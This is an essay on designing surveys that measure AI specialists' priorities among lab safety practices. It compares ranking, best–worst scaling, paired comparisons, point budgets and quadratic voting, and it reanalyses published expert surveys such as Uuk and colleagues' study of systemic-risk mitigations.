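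The surest remedy is to make people actually pay the cost. *PRISM-X* (2026) did this with subscriptions to AI assistants. Participants stated the most they would pay per week for each of four assistants, and the researchers picked one assistant at random. Anyone who bid at least its cost price got access at that price, and the rest got nothing. Bidding honestly is the best policy because the bid doesn't affect the price. If an assistant is worth $5 to you, bidding $3 could mean missing the chance to buy it for $4, and bidding $8 could mean paying $7 for it.

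Researchers can't test a specialist's support for a three-month delay to another company's model by actually selling the delay, but a game with consequences for the players can partly substitute for a real sale. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Many chose the unsafe option in the first round, contrary to the researchers' original model. The game is much simpler than running an AI lab, but the result suggests caution about what people say they would do when safety puts them at a disadvantage.

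Some remedies only require changing the survey's wording. For a study of carbon-neutral labels, Ozdemir Oluk (2024) planned to warn participants that people tend to overstate their preferences in surveys, ask them to promise honest answers, and remind them of their limited budgets. A survey of AI specialists could ask them to answer as if they had to defend the delay to the lab's board. Since a warning might also lead respondents to understate their support, only a random half should see it.

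The US government took up the problem after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In 1993 an expert panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow recommended asking people to vote for or against a programme at a stated price, rather than asking them to name a sum. The panel also wanted evidence that answers change with the size of what is on offer. For a safety practice, a survey could ask a random half of the sample about a three-month delay and the other half about a six-month delay. If the same share of each half accepts, people are probably reacting to the idea of a delay and ignoring its length. A ladder, which asks each person about several delays in turn, is a weaker test because respondents can see the number change and may feel that their answer should too.

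Specifying a tradeoff is difficult when nobody knows its real size. If a questionnaire says an audit would cause a three-month delay, some specialists will take that as information and others will think it absurd. It helps to begin with "suppose" and to take the figures from published proposals where possible. It also helps to ask separately how long a delay the respondent expects. Someone who would tolerate a two-month delay and expects one month supports the audit in practice. Someone who would tolerate four months but expects six doesn't, despite being more willing to wait. With both answers, a survey designer can tell disagreements about facts from disagreements about priorities.

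Some respondents will reject the question itself. In the Delphi study, experts had to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems on a scale built around harm to people and institutions. Several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than the importance of the risk, and Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of the main figures. In an audit survey, a specialist might believe that audits needn't delay anything, or that a lab that can't wait for an audit shouldn't be building the model. If the only options are yes and no, they may choose "no" and look like an opponent of audits.

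The questionnaire should therefore include the answer "I don't accept these as the options", with space for a reason. Suppose that 65% of respondents would commission the audit and accept a three-month delay, 20% would release without it, and 15% reject the premise. Support is then 65% of all respondents, or 76% of those who accepted the premise, and readers need both figures.

Facing a tradeoff might also change what people value. In *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, An registered an experiment to test this with AI traffic systems. One group repeatedly chooses between efficiency, safety and privacy, while a control group reads a neutral description. Both groups then rate the importance of all three. Until there is better evidence, surveys that include both agreement and tradeoff questions should put the agreement questions first, so that the tradeoffs can't influence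 those answers.

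## Making respondents choose among practices

A question about a three-month delay makes respondents weigh one practice against one cost. They could still accept the same delay for every practice on the list, which wouldn't help a lab that can introduce only a few of them this year. To learn which practices should come first, a survey designer has to make respondents choose among them. The AI Policy Institute did this with pairs of policies in its voter survey, but a list of a dozen or more practices needs other methods.

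The table compares four of them for a list of 12 practices, starting with the easiest to set up. Twelve practices make 66 pairs (12 × 11 / 2).

| Method | What each respondent does | Pairs compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a fixed number | Ticks 4 of the 12 | 32 |
| Full ranking | Puts all 12 in order | 66 |
| Paired comparison | Answers 66 questions about two practices each | 66 |
| Best–worst scaling | Picks the best and worst in 9 sets of 4 | 45 |

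Someone who ticks 4 practices places each of them above each of the other 8, which makes 32 comparisons. The ticks don't show the order within either group.

### Picking ten measures out of 27

The most useful example is *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, for which Risto Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts and received 76 responses. Of the respondents, 29 specialised in AI safety, and the other 47 worked on AI in connection with critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Only six of the 76 worked in industry, whereas about half of the 2023 panel worked at AI labs.

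The experts rated how much they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four kinds of risk, for a total of 108 ratings per person. They also picked the ten measures that they thought would together reduce systemic risks most. Because the same people did both tasks, readers can compare the specialists' answers when they could endorse every measure with their answers when they had to choose.

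The average agreement rate across all measures and risks was 61%, compared with 85% in 2023. Agreement ranged from 16%, on whether unlearning techniques (methods for removing knowledge from a trained model) would reduce risks to democracy, to 91%, on whether incident reporting would reduce risks to critical sectors. Asking whether a measure would reduce a particular risk may therefore produce more varied answers than asking whether labs should adopt it. But the two panels also differed, so the change in question may not explain the whole gap.

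The next table shows some of the measures that did well in either task or did much better in one than in the other. The agreement figures are averages over the four risks.

| Measure | Agreement | Rank by agreement | Picked by | Rank by picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before deployment | 77% | 3 | 64% | 1 |
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 81% | 1 | 55% | 2 |
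| Whistleblower protections | 71% | 7 | 54% | 3 |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 79% | 2 | 53% | 4 |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 69% | 9 | 49% | 5 |
| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | 51% | 24 | 46% | 6 |
| Advanced information security | 53% | 21 | 41% | 10–13 |
| Advanced model access for vetted external researchers | 76% | 4 | 39% | 14 |
| Vetted researcher access | 72% | 6 | 36% | 15 |
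| Unlearning techniques | 32% | 27 | 9% | 27 |

The two orders are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.73 (1 would mean identical orders). The biggest exception is prohibiting high-stakes applications, which rose 18 places. Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts find this measure more effective when combined with other measures, but warn that such shifts may only reflect inconsistent answers to a complex survey.

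A simpler possible explanation is that a rating shows only whether an expert thinks a measure works, while a pick also depends on how well they think it works compared with the rest. About half of the experts thought a prohibition would work, and nearly as many picked it, so perhaps those who believed in it did so strongly. Three-quarters thought advanced researcher access would work, but only 39% included it in their ten picks. Some may have felt that audits already provided the outside scrutiny they wanted.

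### How many picks chance would produce

If 76 experts each picked ten of the 27 measures at random, a measure would appear on 10/27, or 37%, of the lists on average. The standard error would be √(0.37 × 0.63 / 76), or 5.5 percentage points, so 95% of measures would fall within 1.96 × 5.5 points of the average, between about 26% and 48%.

This makes the paper's threshold look weak. The abstract singles out three measures partly because more than 40% of the experts picked them. In the survey, 13 of the 27 measures passed that threshold, but about eight would have passed if the experts had picked at random. Only five measures finished above the range expected by chance: audits, incident reports, whistleblower protections, pre-deployment risk assessments and governance structures. Another five finished below that range, and the other 17 fell within it.

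The result for audits is much stronger. Of the 76 experts, 49 (64%) picked them, which is almost five standard errors above chance. Even after a strict correction for testing 27 measures at once, audits and incident reports remain clearly more popular than chance would explain. It is less certain that audits are more popular than incident reports, because only seven more experts picked them. If the two choices were unrelated, we would expect about 22 experts to have picked only audits and 15 only incident reports. Two equally popular measures would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

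A measure's overall share can fall inside the chance range when groups of experts disagree about it. Overall, 34% picked pre-development risk assessments, which are done before a model is trained. But only 2 of the 29 AI safety specialists picked them, compared with 24 of the other 47 experts. That gap is far too large to be chance, even allowing for comparisons on all 27 measures. Some experts commented that nobody can reliably predict a model's specific risks before training it, and perhaps many of the AI safety specialists agreed. A survey designer should therefore look at the main groups separately before concluding that a measure has no particular appeal.

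If each respondent picks k of n practices, the chance benchmark is k/n, the probability that a respondent choosing at random would pick a given practice. If respondents can pick "up to ten", k is the average number they picked.

### How the list affects the picks

A list can favour a measure by defining it more broadly than the others. In the 2024 survey, "risk-focused governance structures" included board risk committees, chief risk officers, ethics boards, internal audit teams and a requirement for several people to authorise important decisions. An expert could choose all of these with one pick. In the 2023 survey, three of them were separate statements, which together scored slightly below average.

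Outside scrutiny had the opposite problem because the list divided it into third-party audits, outside assessment of a company's testing procedures, and two kinds of access for vetted researchers. An expert who wanted outside scrutiny but saw little difference between these measures might choose only one. If 60% of a panel want outside scrutiny and split their choices evenly among three versions of it, each version gets only 20%. Agree/disagree ratings don't have this problem, because respondents can agree with all three.

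Before asking a choice question, the survey designer should check that a lab could adopt each item on its own and that no item is mostly contained in another. Testing two versions of the list on random halves of a large sample would show how much the grouping of items affects the answers. With a small panel, it is more practical to group similar measures under headings and ask respondents to choose among the headings first.

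The order of the list matters too. *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes*, a randomised trial in health research, found that the order in which outcomes appeared affected how participants rated them. Someone who is tired of choosing may also tick the first ten measures that seem reasonable. The survey should therefore randomise the order of the practices for each respondent.

### What the experts had to assume

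Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. This helps experts to judge the same thing, but it also removes some of the main objections they raised in their comments, such as the lack of standard evaluation methods and the need for independent, competent auditors. The 64% is therefore the share of experts who would include well-run audits in their ten, and fewer might include audits as labs currently conduct them.

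The assumption probably helps measures that are hard to carry out well more than it helps simple ones. A designer could estimate the size of this effect by giving half the respondents the assumption and asking the other half about the measure "as a typical lab would carry it out next year".

The survey's result on feasibility is weaker than it sounds. The paper reports that at least 91% of the experts thought each measure was technically feasible, but "not feasible" was just one option on the effectiveness scale, and the 91% includes everyone who chose something else, even "I don't know". The instruction to assume good execution may also have discouraged people from choosing "not feasible", because a measure that nobody can carry out can't be well executed.

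For example, an average of 8% of experts called unlearning techniques infeasible, so the paper's method counts the other 92% as finding them feasible. But when rating the techniques' effect on critical sectors, 23 of the 76 experts (30%) answered "I don't know", and some of them may have had no view on feasibility either. Experts who left comments considered the techniques too new and not robust enough. Asking separately "Could a lab carry this out reliably today?", with the answers "yes", "no" and "I don't know", would have shown how many experts shared this view.

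### Ranking the whole list

A full ranking shows the order among a person's favourites, which simply ticking them doesn't, but it is much harder to produce. Ranking 27 measures means deciding the order of 351 pairs, and most people have clearer views about the top and bottom of the list than about whether something belongs in 13th or 14th place.

One solution is to have respondents rank only the items they consider most and least important. In the 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of the American public, respondents saw 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty and good manners. They chose the three most desirable, then the best of those three, then the three least important, and finally the least important of all. These four answers sort the 13 qualities into five levels without requiring anyone to order the seven in the middle.

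Respondents can also rank practices in stages. In a trial described below, researchers asked patients and clinicians to choose the better half of a 16-item list and then rank each half separately. A panel of AI specialists could do the same with a list of 12 to 16 practices.

With a less committed sample, some rankings will be careless. A designer can estimate how many by adding a question with a known answer, such as ranking a day, a week, a month and a year by length. Four items have 24 possible orders, so if the starting order is random, one careless answer in 24 will be right by luck. If C is the share of correct answers, the share of careless ones is (1 − C) × 24/23. When 90% are correct, about 10% are careless. Careless answers move every practice towards the middle of the ranking, so real preferences look weaker than they are. Randomising the starting order stops careless answers from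 favouring whatever comes first, but it doesn't remove this effect.

### How rankings and ratings differ

The 1980 survey included an experiment comparing the two methods. Alwin and Krosnick analysed the results for parents in *The measurement of values in surveys*, and *The Measurement of Values for Children* gives detailed figures from the same experiment. Of the parents analysed, 655 did the partial ranking described above, and 318 rated each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

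Both groups put the qualities in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.966, and honesty came first in both. But the ratings were closer together. On five-level scales, the highest and lowest averages were 0.9 points apart in the rating group and 2.3 points apart in the ranking group. A quarter of the rating group called being neat and clean "extremely important", while only 6% of the ranking group put it among their top three.

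Ratings were good enough to show the overall order for these parents, but they may not be when ratings are closer to the top of the scale. The parents' average rating was 78% of the way up the scale, compared with 85% in the 2023 survey of AI specialists. Five practices in that survey were above 94%, too close together to have a reliable order.

The two methods differed more on which values go together. In the rankings, obedience and good manners were at one end of a single dimension, and curiosity and good judgment were at the other. In the ratings, parents who valued obedience more also tended to value independence more, and the two underlying factors had a correlation of 0.68. This is probably because some parents rated everything highly, which they couldn't do in a ranking, where moving one quality up means moving another down.

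Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the differences along this dimension in the rankings but only 27% in the ratings. The report reasonably treats this as evidence in favour of ranking, but ranking also distorts the results. If people ranked 13 items at random, every pair of items would have a correlation of −1/12, because each rank can be used only once. Some of the apparent opposition between obedience and independence therefore comes from the method.

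Krosnick and Alwin, in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, tested the assumption that correlations stay the same whether respondents rate or rank items. Researchers haven't agreed on which method is better. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, argued that ratings were more valid.

In a survey of AI specialists, the clearest advantage of ranking is that it makes groups easier to compare. On an agree/disagree scale, lab staff could seem to support the practices more than other specialists do just because they use the top of the scale more. In a ranking, everyone's ranks have the same average, so groups can differ only in how they order the practices.

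A more recent test used a panel much closer in size to a typical panel of AI specialists. Del Grande and Kaczorowski (2023), in *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, randomly assigned 36 patients and clinicians in Quebec to rate or rank 41 ways of improving heart care. Each group's final list had 16 items, 11 of which were on both lists. The top six were the same, in slightly different orders, but each group's seventh choice was not on the other group's list.

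Some of that disagreement could come from the small size of the groups rather than the method. Only 17 raters and 13 rankers finished, and two groups that small might well differ even if they used the same method. No two groups did the same task, so the study can't show how much disagreement to expect by chance. People did seem to find ranking harder. Five of the 18 rankers dropped out, compared with one of the 18 raters. That difference could be luck, but one that large would be serious in a panel of 50.

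A survey can use ratings to shorten a list of practices, then ask respondents to rank those that remain. In *Care priorities for stroke patients developing cognitive difficulties*, UK professionals first rated ten options in each of five clinical scenarios. Their approval was so consistent across the scenarios that the researchers added a round that required respondents to rank the same options from 1 to 10. AI safety surveys could also follow ratings with rankings, as long as the first round doesn't eliminate practices for scoring only a few hundredths of a point lower.

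### Comparing practices two at a time

Choosing between two practices is easier than ordering twelve, but comparing every pair requires many more questions. Twelve practices make 66 pairs, which at ten seconds each would take 11 minutes, as long as the median respondent spent on the entire 2023 survey. A list of 27 makes 351 pairs, which would take almost an hour.

Not everyone has to see every pair. If 50 specialists each answer a random 20 of the 66 questions, each pair gets about 15 answers. That is too few to judge a pair by itself, but a statistical model can combine them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each practice a strength, s. The probability that a respondent prefers practice i to practice j is

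P(i over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose audits have a strength of 3, red teaming 2 and staged deployment 1. Respondents should then choose audits over red teaming in 3/(3+2), or 60%, of comparisons, and red teaming over staged deployment in 2/(2+1), or 67%. The survey designer doesn't know these strengths in advance, so a computer finds the values that make the observed choices most likely. Only the ratios matter, so doubling every strength would leave the expected percentages the same.

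The designer can also check the model by using two of the odds to predict a third. The odds are 3 to 2 for audits over red teaming and 2 to 1 for red teaming over staged deployment. Multiplying them gives odds of 3 to 1, so audits should beat staged deployment 75% of the time. If they win only 55%, a single scale of strength can't describe the panel's choices. People may be comparing different pairs on different grounds, such as cost for one pair and effectiveness for another.

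A single respondent can also have circular preferences, choosing audits over red teaming, red teaming over staged deployment, and staged deployment over audits. Someone who answers at random will do this for a quarter of all sets of three practices, so a rate near 25% suggests guessing. But a panel's majority preferences can be circular even if every member is consistent. If a third of the panel rank three practices A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The model gives all three practices the same strength, which hides how divided the panel is.

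### Best–worst scaling

Best–worst scaling gets more information from each question. A respondent sees four practices and picks the one a lab should adopt first and the one it could most easily do without. The first pick ranks above the other three and the second ranks below the remaining two, so the answers settle five of the six pairs and leave only the order of the middle two unknown.

With 12 practices, labelled A to L, nine sets are enough to show each practice three times:

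ADGJ, AEHL, AFIK, BDHK, BEIJ, BFGL, CDIL, CEGK, CFHJ

No two practices appear together more than once, and each appears with only nine of the other eleven. A, for example, never appears with B or C. Randomly assigning the letters to practices for each respondent solves this, because every pair will then appear together for some respondents. Varying the order of the sets and of the practices within them is also sensible.

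The simplest score for a practice is

(times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown.

The score runs from −1, if everyone always picks the practice as worst, to 1, if everyone always picks it as best. In a panel of 50, each practice appears 150 times. The counts below are invented.

| Practice | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | 75 | 6 | 0.46 |
| Staged deployment | 20 | 20 | 0.00 |
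| Pausing development | 50 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Notifying other labs | 3 | 81 | −0.52 |

Staged deployment and pausing have the same score, but few people feel strongly about staged deployment, while the panel is split over pausing. A report should always include both counts as well as the score.

If respondents picked at random, they would choose a given practice as best in a quarter of its appearances and as worst in another quarter. Its average score would be 0, with a standard error of √(0.5/150), or 0.058, so scores between about −0.11 and 0.11 could easily be due to chance.

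Best–worst scaling suits this subject because it works even if respondents like everything on the list. A specialist who strongly agrees with all 12 practices still has to name a best and a worst in each set, making 18 picks in total. The method becomes tedious for long lists, since showing each of 27 measures three times in sets of four would take at least 21 sets. A designer would do better to shorten the list first.

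### What a choice among practices can hide

A ranking doesn't show whether the respondent wants any of the practices. Two specialists could rank 12 practices identically even if one would require all of them and the other none. Likewise, in the 2024 survey, an expert who thought four measures would be enough still had to pick ten. The lowest-ranked practice may still be popular, only less so than the rest.

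The 2024 survey partly avoided this problem by also collecting ratings. Without ratings, a survey designer can ask respondents to mark the point in their ranking below which a lab shouldn't have to adopt the practices. In best–worst scaling, the designer can follow up by asking whether labs should adopt all, some or none of the four practices in a set. The designer can then report both the order of the practices and how far down the list support extends.

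Rankings also force people to separate practices they consider equal, and they treat every step as the same size, even though first place may be far ahead of second and second barely ahead of sixth. *What are the top priorities of patients and clinicians*, the main study from the Quebec panel, warns that this can lead researchers to cut a list at an arbitrary point.

Making respondents choose between practices they rate equally does little harm to the group result if the order of the options is random. Suppose that 35% of a panel prefer audits, 35% prefer red teaming, and 30% can't separate them and tick whichever comes first. If audits always come first, they will appear to win by 65% to 35%. If each practice comes first half of the time, the result will be 50% to 50%, which is correct for the panel as a whole but looks the same as the result from an evenly split panel in which everyone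 has a firm view. Adding a "no real difference" option makes it possible to distinguish the two cases. However, people who want to finish quickly may choose that option every time, so it is safer in a short survey of specialists than in a paid public panel.

The hardest problem is that some practices work only together. An audit may achieve little if employees are afraid to tell the auditors what they know. If so, the value of whistleblower protections depends on whether the lab also has audits. Uuk and colleagues asked for a combination of ten measures, but the published totals count each measure separately. Readers therefore can't tell which measures people wanted together, or confirm the suggestion that experts valued a prohibition more as part of a package.

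The individual lists could suggest whether experts saw two practices as complements or substitutes. Of the 76 experts, 49 picked audits and 41 picked whistleblower protections. If the choices were otherwise unrelated, about 25 people would have picked both, slightly fewer than 49 × 41 / 76 because each pick uses up one of a person's ten places. An overlap of 35 would suggest that experts saw the two as complements, and an overlap of 16 would suggest substitutes. A high overlap wouldn't be proof, because people who favour outside accountability in general might pick both without thinking that either needs the other.

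Asking directly about a few combinations is more reliable. Specialists could estimate how much audits alone, whistleblower protections alone, and the two together would reduce the chance of a serious accident. If someone answers 10%, 2% and 25%, combining the practices adds 13 percentage points to the sum of their separate effects. Twelve practices make 66 pairs, so the designer has to decide in advance which combinations to ask about. If one practice is useless without another, the two should be listed as a single item, even though this broader item will have an advantage over narrower ones.

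## Asking respondents to divide a fixed budget

A budget question gives respondents a fixed amount of points, money or staff to divide among practices, so whatever they give to one is no longer available for the others. Unlike a ranking, their answers can show how much more one practice matters than another, which a lab needs to know when it has to assign people to both audits and red teaming.

Suppose that three specialists strongly agree that labs should adopt all four practices in the next table. An agree/disagree survey couldn't tell these people apart. But when a researcher asks them to divide 100 points according to how much each practice matters, they give these invented answers:

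| Practice | First specialist | Second specialist | Third specialist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | 40 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| Red teaming by outsiders | 30 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Incident reporting | 20 | 10 | 20 | 17 |
| Protection against espionage | 10 | 5 | 55 | 23 |

The first two specialists would also give identical rankings, even though the first thinks audits matter 1.3 times as much as red teaming and the second thinks they matter nearly five times as much.

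Protection against espionage has the second-highest average because one person gave it 55 points. Two of the three specialists put it last, and its median is only 10. A report on a small panel should give the medians and the full spread as well as the averages.

### Points, prices and votes

Dividing 100 points is the easiest of the three main procedures to explain. The designer has to say what the points stand for, because someone who considers incident reporting vital but cheap may give it many points if they represent importance and few if they represent money.

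A fixed budget also gives respondents a reason to exaggerate. If a lab planned to follow the totals, a specialist who wanted to influence it would do best to give all 100 points to one favourite, since the hundredth point adds as much to the total as the first. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which budgets of this kind limited people to one or two key issues.

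In a priced choice, each practice has a cost, and respondents choose practices until the money runs out. Cities use this format, known as knapsack voting, when residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) reviews several ballot formats, including this one, and notes that simpler formats take less effort but capture less detail about preferences.

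For example, a lab might have ten staff to assign, with audits needing six, protection against espionage five, red teaming four and incident reporting two. Five packages leave no room for another practice:

- audits and red teaming
- audits and incident reporting
- protection against espionage and red teaming
- protection against espionage and incident reporting
- red teaming and incident reporting

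Someone who chose among these at random would pick each of the two cheaper practices 60% of the time and each of the two expensive ones 40%. A cheap practice can therefore look popular just because it fits into the budget easily, so the designer should compare how often respondents pick each practice with how often random choice would pick it.

Quadratic voting gives respondents credits to buy votes for or against each practice. Casting n votes on one practice costs n² credits, so 100 credits buy 10 votes on one practice or 5 on each of four. The nth vote on a practice adds 2n − 1 credits to the total, so the first costs 1 credit, the second 3 and the third 5.

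The rising price makes it sensible to spread votes in proportion to how much one cares. Suppose that a respondent values each vote on practice i at vᵢ and has B credits. The total value is highest, ignoring the need for whole votes, when

nᵢ = vᵢ√B / √(v₁² + v₂² + …).

Someone who cares about audits and red teaming in the ratio 4 to 3 should spend 100 credits on 8 votes for audits (64 credits) and 6 for red teaming (36 credits). If every vote took the same number of credits, that person would do best to spend all 100 on audits.

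The result is less exact if respondents can buy only whole votes. The second specialist in the example might buy 9, 3, 2 and 1 votes, for 95 credits. Audits would then seem to matter three times as much as red teaming, instead of almost five times.

*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) summarises a proof by Lalley and Weyl that quadratic voting leads to the best result for the group as a whole if everyone agrees on the chance that one more vote will change the outcome. But the paper notes that nobody has rigorously compared the method with more established voting systems. The proof also gives little support for using the method in surveys, because survey votes decide nothing and the credits have no value outside the survey.

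### What share of staff should work on safety

The 2023 survey of specialists included a statement well suited to a budget question, that "a significant fraction" of lab employees should work on safety and alignment rather than capabilities. Of the 51 respondents, 37 strongly agreed, 12 somewhat agreed, 2 were neutral and nobody disagreed, for a mean of 1.69. Schuett and colleagues' appendix gives similar means for lab staff (1.68), academics (1.82) and civil society (1.64).

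More safety staff means fewer people for other work, but agreement that a lab should have "a significant fraction" of its staff work on safety doesn't show how much other work respondents would give up. They could have 5% or 50% in mind.

A better question would be:

*Imagine an AGI lab with 100 technical staff. How many should work mainly on each of the following? Your answers should add up to 100.*

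- Making models more capable
- Making models safer and better aligned
- Research that serves both aims about equally
- Other technical work, such as security and infrastructure

Specialists disagree about what counts as safety work, so without the third option, two respondents who want a lab to do the same work could divide the budget very differently.

The survey should then ask the same question about computing power, because a lab could assign 30% of its researchers to safety but give them only 5% of its computing power. The survey should also ask how respondents think leading labs divide both resources today. If two people want 20% of staff to work on safety, but one thinks the current figure is 5% and the other thinks it is 25%, the first wants labs to raise that share and the second wants them to lower it.

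For a possible rule, the designer needs one more question, about the smallest safety share the respondent would accept. An ideal share isn't a minimum, since someone whose ideal is 30% may be content with 15%. Suppose that 51 specialists gave these answers:

| Safety share of technical staff | Specialists whose minimum is at least this high |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49 (96%) |
| 10% | 42 (82%) |
| 20% | 29 (57%) |
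| 30% | 15 (29%) |
| 50% | 5 (10%) |

All of this would be compatible with the 2023 answers. The median minimum lies between 20% and 30%. If the panel were a random sample, a 95% interval for the wider field's median would run from the 19th to the 33rd smallest answer, which is from just over 10% to just under 30%. The table shows how many people would insist on each share, and a few more might accept it.

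### How budgets compare with ratings in experiments

The best evidence on budgets comes from quadratic voting experiments with the American public. None of the experiments below had AI specialists allocate a lab's money or staff.

Quarfoot and colleagues recruited registered voters from an online panel in February 2016 and asked about ten policies, such as the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers. They randomly assigned people to rate the policies on a seven-point scale (1,095 people), to vote on them with 100 credits (1,048), or to rate them and then vote (1,055).

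| | Ratings | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 68% | 65% |
| Average time spent answering | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Policies on which people revised their answer | 8% | 35% |
| Gave strong answers on at least eight policies | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Average score for the experience, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

The fourth row comes from the people who did both tasks, and the other rows compare the groups that did only one task. A strong answer was a rating at either end of the scale or at least three votes. The time excludes a 90-second video that explained the voting.

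The voters reconsidered their answers more often, but that doesn't prove the answers were better, because people who run out of credits have to go back and change something. Quarfoot and colleagues therefore also asked which issues people wanted to know more about so that they could take action. People asked for information on 42.3% of the policies they rated most favourably and on 42.8% of those that got at least three votes in favour. The two formats were therefore about equally good at identifying strong supporters as a group. But voting also divided this group further, since people who cast six or more votes were more likely to want information than those who cast three. Respondents gave up nothing by ticking a box for information, so this is a weak test of how much they cared.

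A better test is to compare people's answers with how they would give away money. *I Can Show What I Really Like* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. One was about social causes and the other about the quality of a video. Participants either rated the options or voted on them with a fixed budget of credits, then said how much of a possible $35 lottery prize they would donate to each option. Votes matched the donations better than ratings did, with a medium to large effect, as long as people had enough credits.

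*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) used a larger and more representative sample of 3,551 US adults. The study randomly assigned people to give ordinary ratings, to give ratings and then say how important each issue was to them personally, or to spend 100 credits on ten issues. Participants could later donate part of a $100 lottery prize to groups for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them answered again and could write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage.

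Donations varied more steeply with answers from quadratic voting than with ordinary ratings. On gun control, moving from one end of the scale to the other was associated with a change in donations 0.59 standard deviations larger under quadratic voting than under ratings. On the later tasks, the estimates for voting were at least twice those for ratings, but they were less certain because the sample was smaller. Adding the importance question raised the later estimates by at most half, and its improvement over ordinary ratings was not statistically significant on any task.

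Votes can have a steeper slope than ratings without predicting donations any better. When donations are measured in standard deviations, the slope equals the correlation divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If votes cluster near the middle of their scale and ratings cluster at the ends, votes will have a steeper slope even if both correlate equally with donations. Cavaillé and colleagues concede that voting barely improved the ratio of signal to noise.

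Their result on equal pay for women is more relevant to surveys with near-unanimous answers. Most people strongly supported equal pay, so the ratings hardly varied. With quadratic voting, the share of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes, as we would expect if women care more about the issue on average. The importance question also showed part of this difference. A fixed budget can therefore reveal real variation behind near-universal agreement, at least among the public.

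It is less clear whether the method's advantage over ratings comes from the budget, the quadratic prices or both. *In a nutshell* (Crowd Dynamics Lab, 2022), a summary of the Mechanical Turk research, reports preliminary results from a third experiment suggesting that neither a budget with a constant price per vote nor quadratic prices without a budget differed significantly from ratings. These results don't establish the summary's conclusion that both parts are necessary, because two methods can each fail to beat ratings significantly in a small experiment and still be nearly as good as a third that succeeds. The right test would compare constant and quadratic prices directly, which Cavaillé and colleagues list as a question for future research.

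Point allocation is the simplest procedure, but it has the weakest evidence. People seem to like it. In *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), respondents tried both ranking projects and dividing points among them. They rated point allocation 7.63 out of 10 for expressing their preferences, compared with 6.06 for ranking, and 75% preferred point allocation. But these figures are consistent with a sample of just 16 people, and respondents can feel that a method expresses their preferences well without giving accurate answers. When they had to choose between a complex, accurate method and a simple, less accurate one, they leaned towards the simple one.

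### How budget questions go wrong

Equal splits are hard to interpret. A specialist who gives 25 points to each of four practices may value them equally or may want to finish quickly. Quadratic voting has the same problem, because a respondent can cast three votes on each of ten items with only 90 credits. Equal splits also pull each practice's average toward 25, which hides how strongly other respondents favor some practices. If 30% of a panel split their points equally and the rest give audits an average of 40, the overall average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 40, or 35.5. A designer can ask anyone who splits equally whether they consider the practices equally important, and report the averages with and without those who say they had no clear view.

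Rounding is a less serious problem. Most people will answer in multiples of five or ten, so a two-point difference between practices means little. In the staffing question, respondents may also answer 50 because they have no idea.

The way options are grouped can greatly affect the results. Suppose a list has four items, one of which is "outside scrutiny". Someone who splits 100 points equally gives it 25. If the designer replaces it with audits, red teaming and researcher access, the list has six items, and the same person gives outside scrutiny 50 points in total. Splitting a category can therefore make it look too important when respondents divide points. When they pick a fixed number of items instead, splitting makes each of the narrower items look unpopular. Starting with broad categories helps with both problems.

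Practices also need different numbers of staff, which importance scores don't take into account. The first specialist in the earlier example gave audits 40 points and incident reporting 20. If audits need six staff and incident reporting needs two, audits get 6.7 points per person and incident reporting gets 10, so incident reporting is the better use of the next two staff. The analyst should calculate these ratios, not the respondent. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023) reports that voters were slowest when the format asked about value for money, and that dividing points was among the next slowest formats.

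Some practices achieve nothing below a certain level of funding. Suppose audits and espionage protection each need at least 40% of a safety budget to work. Half of the panel gives 60% to audits and nothing to espionage protection, and the other half does the reverse. Each specialist's plan funds one of the two practices adequately, but the average gives each 30%, which is too little for either to work. The same problem arises when two practices are useful only together, as audits and whistleblower protections may be. A priced choice handles both cases better, because respondents buy whole practices and the designer can offer a pair as one package.

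Respondents may also think the budget itself is wrong. The first specialist, who gave audits 40%, might want to double a lab's safety budget, while the second, who gave them 70%, might want to halve it. The first would then spend 80% of today's budget on audits and the second only 35%. The survey should therefore ask how large the budget should be before asking how to divide it.

Cavaillé and colleagues warn that people given too few credits in quadratic voting may cut votes almost at random. On Mechanical Turk, votes cast with medium and large budgets matched donations better than votes cast with small ones. Too many credits can also cause problems. Quarfoot and colleagues noticed that surprisingly few people cast zero votes on an issue, perhaps because they spent leftover credits on issues they had no opinion about. The instructions should say that it is fine to leave credits unspent.

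### Matching the procedure to the decision

Asking respondents to divide points or percentages works best when the actual decision is how to divide something, such as staff, computing power or a grant fund. The question then resembles the decision, and an extreme answer has a clear meaning. The method works poorly for comparing a dozen practices, since few people can say whether the ninth deserves four points or six.

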